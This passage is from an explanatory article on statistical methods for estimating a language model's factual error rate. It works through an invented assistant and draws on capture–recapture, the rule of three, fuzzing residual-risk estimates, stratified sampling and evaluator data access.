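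*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) uses a directed search to find language model errors. Its algorithm tests a model on paragraphs from a large knowledge base, then moves to paragraphs similar to those where it failed. It drops unproductive starting points and stops when the budget runs out. The search can find many errors about documented facts, but it cannot test facts missing from the knowledge base, so it would miss the invented assistant's errors on undocumented matters.

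### Why a directed search gives no error rate

Suppose a tester checks the invented assistant's replies to 100 random queries and finds 11 errors. The tester then checks 400 queries similar to the ones that produced those errors and finds another 169. Now 180 of the 500 replies are wrong, or 36%, but the assistant's true error rate is 10.8%. Only the first 100 queries give a valid estimate, because the tester chose the rest based on earlier errors and does not know how likely each query was to be selected.

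The number of errors found is also an unreliable way to compare models, because it depends on the search budget and the searcher's skill as well as on the model. The assistant makes 108,000 errors in a million queries. A model with half its error rate would still make 54,000, which is more than enough for a good search to find 180.

A search can still help estimate the error rate if the tester uses it to define a stratum. Suppose that, based on the search, questions about local transport seem especially error-prone, and that they make up 2% of queries. The tester draws new random samples from that stratum and from all other queries, and finds error rates of 45% in the stratum and 10.1% elsewhere.

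0.02 × 45% + 0.98 × 10.1% = 10.8%

The samples have to be new because the tester chose the stratum based on errors already found in it. Reusing the queries that led to this choice would probably overstate the model's error rate on local transport.

### Comparing two lists of errors

Another approach is to compare the results of two separate searches. In a method called capture–recapture, ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked.

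Suppose two teams test the same assistant. Team A finds 40 kinds of error and team B finds 50, with 10 kinds in common. Team A therefore found 10 of team B's 50 kinds, or 20%. If the searches were independent and every kind was equally easy to find, team A should also have found about 20% of all kinds, which implies a total of

40/0.20 = (40 × 50)/10 = 200 kinds

The teams have found 80 different kinds between them, out of an estimated total of 200, so about 120 remain. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only ten matches. With seven matches the estimated total would be 286, and with thirteen it would be 154.

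A more serious problem is that some errors are easier for both teams to find. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the chances that teams A and B find kind i. With average results, the estimate would be

(Σ aᵢ)(Σ bᵢ)/Σ aᵢbᵢ

This estimate equals the true number of errors only if the two teams' chances of finding an error are uncorrelated across kinds of error. If both teams look in the same places, their chances are positively correlated, so they find more of the same errors and the estimate is too low.

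| Kinds of error | True number | Found by team A | Found by team B | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Hard to find | 400 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Total | 500 | 40 | 50 | 9.5 |

Here the formula gives 40 × 50/9.5, or about 210, although there are 500 kinds. If neither team can find certain errors, the estimate can fall short by any amount. For example, two teams that check answers only against the public web could agree closely and both miss every error about undocumented matters. Conversely, if the teams divide the subjects between them, they will have few matches and the estimate will be too high. A third team's list can help reveal such dependence, but not errors that none of the three could have found.

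The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind of error. Suppose the teams sort the same findings in four ways.

| Definition of a kind | Team A | Team B | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad subject, such as transport | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Type of mistake, such as wrong bus times | 40 | 50 | 10 | 200 |
| Type of mistake in one county | 80 | 100 | 5 | 1,600 |
| Individual fact | 120 | 150 | 0 | No estimate |

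Finer definitions produce longer lists with a smaller share of matches, so the estimated total rises from 10 to 1,600. If there are no matches, the formula divides by zero. Blind-spot mass similarly depends on how its states are defined.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture–recapture for flaws found by random software testing on similar grounds. It is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and the two sets of results are not independent. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) nevertheless sets out six conditions for using the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents are missing from incomplete logs, but all its data are synthetic.

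Even a correct total would not give an error rate, because the 200 kinds of error might cause one wrong answer in a thousand or one in three, depending on how often users ask the affected questions.

### No errors in n trials

A random sample can limit the rate of a serious error even if that error never appears. Suppose an error affects a share p of queries. The chance that n random queries all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors, we set

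(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 3/n, which is why the method is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for samples of more than 30. They wanted to remind surgeons who reported no deaths or complications that such events could still happen.

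Suppose a tester wants to know how often the invented assistant falsely attributes a criminal conviction to a real person. If 1,000 random queries produce no such error, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 cases per million queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million graded replies. The limit is higher for individual strata because each contains fewer queries. Only about 50 of the 1,000 queries concern undocumented matters, so the limit for that stratum is about 6%.

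The rule assumes that the grader would recognise the error. If the grader catches only a share s of these errors, the chance of detecting one in a random reply is sp, and the limit on p becomes 3/(sn). A grader that catches 60% raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.5%. If the grader accepts the same falsehood as the assistant, s is zero and the sample gives no limit on p.

An upper limit is not an estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits as cautious estimates can distort later calculations. For example, a tester might look for five kinds of serious error and find none in 1,000 queries. The upper limit would be 0.3% for each kind, and also 0.3% for all five combined, because none of the queries produced any of them. Adding the five separate limits would instead suggest a combined rate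 of up to 1.5%.

### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers have a similar problem when a program has not crashed. They often use a fuzzer, a tool that runs the program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the program's code as a species. An input that causes a crash belongs to a different species from one that does not, even if both take the same path.

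If no input has caused a crash, every crashing species is still unseen, so the chance that the next input causes a crash cannot exceed the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by the number of inputs. Böhme calls the remaining chance of an undiscovered error the residual risk.

His main example is a one-week test of libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library. The next table compares the Good–Turing estimates for the first day with the limits the rule of three would give.

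| Time | Inputs | Paths taken once | Good–Turing estimate per million inputs | Rule of three limit per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7.0 | 0.047 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.76 | 0.024 |

Both methods divide by the number of inputs, so the rule of three gives the lower figure whenever there are more than three singletons. The Good–Turing figure is higher because it estimates how often an input would do anything new, whether or not it caused a crash. This estimate helps a tester decide whether to continue. After 24 hours, the fuzzer would need about 1.3 million more inputs to find another path. It had found no crashes by the end of the week.

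However, the Good–Turing estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit. If every observed path had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though a rare crash could still occur. The rule of three would give 3/n in that case.

Both calculations assume that the fuzzer draws inputs in the same way throughout. AFL, the fuzzer in Böhme's example, does not, because it keeps inputs that reach new paths and varies them. In early experiments, Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error increases as the search adapts. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing far too early. A tester who follows up a language model's errors with similar questions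 changes the chance of finding particular errors in the same way.

The estimator can also be much too high when one input reaches many new parts of a program. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example that counts sections of code instead of whole paths. The hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch, and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3/100, or 3%. In their experiments on real software, this method's median error was a fifth of the older method's.

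The same correction would help with long answers from a language model. One reply about an unfamiliar village might contain 20 claims that appear nowhere else in the sample. A tester estimating the chance that the next reply contains something new should count the village reply once, not 20 times.

### From crashes to false answers

Böhme's limit applies when a test has found no errors, but the invented assistant gets 10.8% of queries wrong. A tester can still use the Good–Turing estimator to estimate the probability that the next query will reveal a new kind of error. Suppose 1,000 random queries produce 108 errors of 45 kinds, and 27 of those kinds appear only once.

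chance of a new kind of error ≈ 27/1,000 = 2.7%

About a quarter of future errors would then be of a kind that the tester has not seen. The estimated rate of these unseen kinds of error also depends on how finely the tester defines a kind. It ranges from zero, if all errors count as one kind, to the overall error rate of 108/1,000, if every error counts as its own kind. Capture–recapture and Chao1 estimates of the number of kinds have no such upper limit.

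Factual errors are harder to study than crashes because they are harder to grade. A program stops when it crashes, and special tools can detect many less obvious memory errors, so a fuzzer can check more than 100 million inputs in a day. Finding a false answer requires someone to compare it with the truth, which may take an hour for an undocumented matter. It is therefore practical to set a very low upper bound on the rate of serious errors in software, but rarely in factual answers.

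The estimate also depends on where the test questions come from. Böhme's estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the residual risk as the chance of discovery by an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. Likewise, an estimate from ordinary queries does not apply to someone who tries to make the assistant state falsehoods.

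Finally, Böhme assumes that the same input always produces the same result, but a language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The tester can allow for this by treating each draw as a question together with one randomly generated reply. The estimated error rate is then still correct on average, but one correct reply does not show that the model always answers that question correctly. If the model answers it wrongly one time in 20, a single test has a 95% chance of finding no error.

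## What would a representative factuality test look like?

Suppose the company behind the invented assistant wants to publish an overall error rate and one for each of the four strata. The target population is every factual query from the past 12 months, and the sampling frame is the complete log. The model may have changed during the year, so the tester reruns each sampled query on the current version with the user's history and settings. Experts then grade the new replies.

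### How many answers to grade

The tester first decides how precise each result should be. With a margin of m, about 95% of samples give an estimate within m of the truth. This margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the number of answers needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

where p is the error rate the tester expects. A margin of 5 points would be useless for an error rate of 3%, so the well-documented strata need narrower margins. The hours in the next table use the grading times given earlier, from 3 minutes for a well-documented answer to 48 for an undocumented one.

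| Stratum | Expected error rate | Margin | Answers to grade | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densely documented | 3% | 2 points | 280 | 14 |
| Moderately documented | 10% | 3 points | 384 | 19 |
| Sparsely documented | 35% | 5 points | 350 | 70 |
| Undocumented online | 60% | 5 points | 369 | 295 |
| Total | | | 1,383 | 398 |

Each stratum adds its share of queries times its margin to the uncertainty of the overall rate:

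√((0.60 × 2)² + (0.25 × 3)² + (0.10 × 5)² + (0.05 × 5)²) = 1.5 points

Neyman allocation, which minimises the sampling error in the overall rate, would give the same 1.5-point margin with about 1,030 answers. But only about 100 of those answers would come from the undocumented stratum, where the margin would be almost 10 points.

The undocumented stratum takes three quarters of the work but hardly affects the overall margin. If the company accepted a margin of 10 points there, 92 answers would be enough, which would save about 220 hours and raise the overall margin only to 1.6 points. The narrower margin is worth the extra hours only if the company wants to know how the assistant handles undocumented matters specifically.

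The expected error rates may be wrong. If the true rate for densely documented queries were 6%, 280 answers would give a margin of 2.8 points instead of 2. Planning for the worst case, an error rate of 50%, would take 2,401 answers in that stratum alone, so a small pilot study to estimate the rates would take less work. Because only about eight errors are expected among the 280 answers, the tester should also use an interval designed for small counts, such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 1.5% to 5.5% for eight errors.

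### Sorting before grading

Undocumented queries make up 5% of the log, so finding 369 of them requires sorting about 7,400 queries. A random sample of 7,400 would fall short about half the time, but a sample of 8,000 would contain enough about 95% of the time.

This procedure is called two-phase sampling. The tester draws a large random sample, sorts it into strata with a quick method, and then draws a smaller random sample from each stratum for the more laborious grading. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, a 2009 paper in Statistics Canada's journal, lists two-phase sampling among the standard ways to study rare groups whose members can't be identified in advance.

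| Stratum | Queries sorted | Answers graded | Sorted queries per graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely documented | 4,440 | 280 | 15.9 |
| Moderately documented | 1,850 | 384 | 4.8 |
| Sparsely documented | 740 | 350 | 2.1 |
| Undocumented online | 370 | 369 | 1.0 |

The last column gives the weights. Without them, the overall error rate would appear to be about 28%. A study of AI translations from Pali, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), shows the same effect with real data. It oversampled risky passages, and a panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 sampled items. After weighting, the estimate for all 46,479 items was 2.9%.

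The strata's shares of queries are now estimates too, which adds a little uncertainty:

variance = Σ wₕ(pₕ − p)²/n₁ + Σ wₕ²pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

Here n₁ is the number of queries sorted, nₕ is the number graded in stratum h, and p is the overall error rate. The margin rises from 1.52 to 1.56 points. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) uses a simpler formula with p(1 − p)/n₁ as the first term. That formula counts some of the variation twice, so it gives a more cautious margin of 1.68 points.

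An automatic sorter will put some queries in the wrong stratum, but this does not bias the overall estimate if each answer keeps its original weight. Experts look for sources when they grade, so they can also record each query's correct stratum. The tester can then use the corrected strata to calculate each stratum's error rate.

However, misplaced queries can make those rates much less precise, because a few answers may carry very large weights. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. They track this loss of precision with the effective sample size

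(Σ aᵢ)²/Σ aᵢ²

where, for the assistant, aᵢ is the number of queries that answer i represents. The next table shows what happens if the sorter swaps 74 of the 370 undocumented queries with 74 from another stratum.

| Swapped with | Undocumented answers graded | Effective sample size | Margin for undocumented queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 369 | 369 | 5.0 points |
| Sparsely documented queries | 330 | 302 | 5.5 points |
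| Densely documented queries | 300 | 93 | 10.0 points |

The last kind of mistake might happen when a village shares its name with a famous person. The tester would grade only about five of the 74 misplaced queries, and each would count almost 16 times. Doubling the number of graded answers in the densely documented stratum would take only 14 more hours and cut the margin from 10 points to 7.7.

Grading only the queries labelled undocumented would miss undocumented queries that were mislabelled. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a model to screen police crash reports for rare mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, separately estimates how many the screen missed, and adds that estimate to the count.

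### Questions missing from the log

The log leaves out people who don't use the assistant and questions that its users don't ask it. If the company wants an error rate for everything people would like to ask, it needs a second sampling frame. It could pick home addresses at random and ask the residents to write down every factual question they have in a week. The tester would then ask the assistant the questions that the residents hadn't already asked it.

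As in the earlier example, suppose that for every 1,000 logged queries there are 100 unasked questions, half sparsely documented and half undocumented. Suppose also that the diaries miss 100 of the logged queries because they come from users abroad.

| Where the question can appear | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 100 | 10.8 |
| Log and diaries | 900 | 97.2 |
| Diaries only | 100 | 47.5 |
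| Total | 1,100 | 155.5 |

The true error rate is again 14.1%. Adding the estimated totals from the two frames would count the 900 shared questions twice and give 12.6%. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, gives a formula that avoids this:

total = log only + α × (shared, from log) + (1 − α) × (shared, from diaries) + diaries only

The factor α is between 0 and 1, and should be higher if the log sample is more precise. If the estimate for the shared questions is 98 wrong answers from the log sample and 90 from the diaries, an α of 0.9 gives a combined estimate of 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 90 = 97.2.

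The version that takes the least work sets α to 1. Diarists say whether they asked the assistant each question, and the tester grades only the questions they didn't ask it. Grading about 200 of these would give the combined error rate a margin of error of about 1.6 points, or somewhat more because questions from the same person tend to be similar.

The 1997 National Survey of America's Families used this design, as Lohr (2021) describes in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*. It combined a telephone sample with home visits because about 20% of families in poverty had no telephone. Interviewers who visited homes gave the full interview only to households without a telephone. These households supplied 1,488 of the 44,461 interviews, but including them raised the estimated share of children in low-income households by about 3.6 percentage points.

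The design depends on people remembering what they asked. If diarists forgot that they had asked the assistant 10% of the shared questions, unasked questions would seem to make up 16% of the total instead of 9%. The combined error rate would change less, from 14.1% to 13.9%, because the forgotten questions are easier. The tester should still grade some shared questions from the diaries, because a large difference from the log's results would reveal a problem with one of the samples. Questions that people neither ask nor write down, perhaps out of embarrassment, would still be missing.

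### When weights go out of date

The weights describe the year from which the tester drew the queries. If the strata's shares later changed from 60, 25, 10 and 5% to 50, 25, 15 and 10%, and the error rate in each stratum stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 15.3%, but the old weights would still give 10.8%. Each percentage point of queries that moves from the densely documented stratum to the undocumented one adds 0.57 percentage points to the overall rate, so a shift of three points would cause a larger error than the sampling margin.

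The tester can update the shares without grading new replies, but this cannot correct for changes within a stratum, such as a new subject that the assistant handles badly.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much real prompts vary. Their framework, LENS, uses 479,000 WildChat conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared prompts across 192 combinations of period, user type and place. One of their measures, MAUVE, ranges from close to 0 for very different sets of text to close to 1 for very similar ones.

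They also trained three small open models on prompts and responses from one set and tested them on another. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a copy trained on data that matched the test prompts, and chose the better response in each pair.

| Difference between the sets | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the matched copy | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
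| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline 73% average loss is the average share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. Time had a much smaller effect than user type or place, though both the change in prompts and the losses tended to grow as the time gap lengthened. Later prompts also tended to be longer, with more detailed instructions.

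Language may explain part of the difference between places. Seegmiller and Preum meant to keep only English prompts, but their example from Paris is in French. GPT-4o also judged whole responses, not their factual accuracy, so LENS cannot show how much an assistant's error rate would change. It still gives testers a reason to check whether queries have drifted. They could calculate MAUVE between last year's sample and recent queries, compare it with the score for a random split, and draw new questions if the two scores differ widely.

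### A rotating sample

In a rotating design, the tester replaces a quarter of the questions every three months with new ones from the latest log, so each question stays for a year and the sample always spans the past 12 months of queries. Replacing every question each time would also keep the test current, but it would make trends harder to see because two samples differ by chance even if the assistant does not change.

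Let k be the share of questions that two tests have in common, and ρ the correlation between a question's results in the two tests. If both tests have the same margin, then

margin of the change = margin of one test × √(2(1 − kρ))

If each test's estimated error rate has a margin of error of 1.56 points and results on repeated questions have a correlation of 0.7, the estimated change between two tests has a margin of 2.2 points when every question is new and 1.5 points when three quarters are repeated. Always using the same questions would reduce the margin to 1.2 points, but the questions would gradually become outdated.

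Rotation can also separate changes in the assistant from changes in what people ask. In the earlier example, where the assistant improves but its users ask harder questions, the error rate would fall from 10.8% to 8.6% on the old questions but rise to 12.2% on a sample with the new mix. The company could then report that improvements to the assistant had cut the error rate by 2.2 points and that harder questions had added 3.6.

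For this to work, the tester has to keep the questions from the assistant's developers and update the reference answers, since facts such as bus times may change during the year. Changing the grader can also create a false trend in the error rate, so the tester should have the old and new graders mark some of the same replies. When Pinterest's estimates change unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same sample and send the items that most affect the result to experts before accepting the change.

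### What to publish

Readers need enough detail to judge what a published error rate describes. Suppose the experts in the invented test cannot settle 10% of the sparsely documented answers and 20% of the undocumented ones. These unsettled answers are 109 of the 1,383 graded answers, or about 8%, but only 2% of all answers after weighting.

| Item | Statement for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
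| Target population | All factual queries from the past 12 months, in every language |
| Sampling frame | The company's complete query log |
| Exclusions | None from the log; questions that people never asked are outside the population |
| Sample | 7,400 random queries sorted, 1,383 answers graded |
| Weights | Stratum shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5%, estimated from the sorted queries |
| Grader error | How often two experts disagreed on a random subsample, by stratum |
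| Undecidable answers | 2% of all answers after weighting |
| Error rate | 9.2% to 11.2%, depending on the undecidable answers |
| Interval with sampling error | 7.7% to 12.8% |

The range from 9.2% to 11.2% assumes that 80% of the undecidable answers are wrong, but the company would know only that 9.2% of answers were demonstrably wrong and that another 2% might be.

The company should also publish the error and abstention rates for each stratum, so others can apply different weights. It should name the model version and say whether the assistant could search the web. If an automatic grader replaced the experts, readers would need to know how often it missed errors and raised false alarms. Dobi and colleagues correct their results once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The automatic grader described earlier had a false alarm rate of 5%, about a third of its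 measured rate of 14.2%, so its results would need correction.

### Who could run the test

The company itself could run the test most easily. Pinterest has drawn and labelled samples from its own logs every day for more than a year, but it keeps the rates for sensitive topics confidential. Outsiders have little way to check what a company publishes about its users. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of such reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

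The AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, pools 24,521 conversations that users agreed to share between 2023 and 2025. They cover 52 models, with an average of about 470 conversations each. If each conversation contained one factual query and 5% of those queries were undocumented, a typical model would have about 24 undocumented queries, far fewer than the 369 needed. Public collections also lag behind live traffic, by an estimated 6 to 12 months according to the page for *sharetrawl*, a set of publicly shared conversations.

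In a 2026 pilot programme, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each study about 250,000 user conversations from April and May (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only summaries. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other control over the findings.

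This arrangement could help a tester estimate each stratum's share. The researchers could ask Claude to judge how well the web covers each query, with an option for "cannot tell". With 250,000 conversations, chance error would be tiny, but outsiders could not check Claude's judgements against the conversations. Grading the replies would be even harder, because experts would need to read them.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the system also drops groups with too few conversations or users, so rare topics can disappear from the results. Anthropic plans to raise these minimums substantially. The pilot left out business customers and developers who use Claude through its API. A rotating sample would also be a problem, because Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy assessment if it supported research that follows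 the same data over time.

European law may soon give researchers another route. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that vetted researchers will then be able to request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to public health or elections.

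A factuality test might qualify if it concerned false medical or electoral information, but a test of village bus times probably would not. It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers, because the designation rests on its search function and, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, many replies do not involve a search. Unvetted researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which would not include private conversations.

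An evaluator working inside the company could draw the sample and grade replies without any queries leaving the company. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the heads of both companies said they would welcome outside evaluators, and that a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such work. Anthropic has since announced an arrangement of this kind with METR, in October, and OpenAI announced one with four organisations in November. Whether an evaluator could run a factuality test would depend on the scope of its agreement and on its freedom to publish the result.

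A tester could recruit a random sample of the assistant's users without the company's help and ask them to donate their queries. If each donated 20 factual queries, 370 people would supply the 7,400 needed for sorting. The tester would grade about four queries per person. A correlation of 0.05 between results from the same person would widen the intervals by only about 7%. A greater concern is that people who decline to share their queries may ask about different things.
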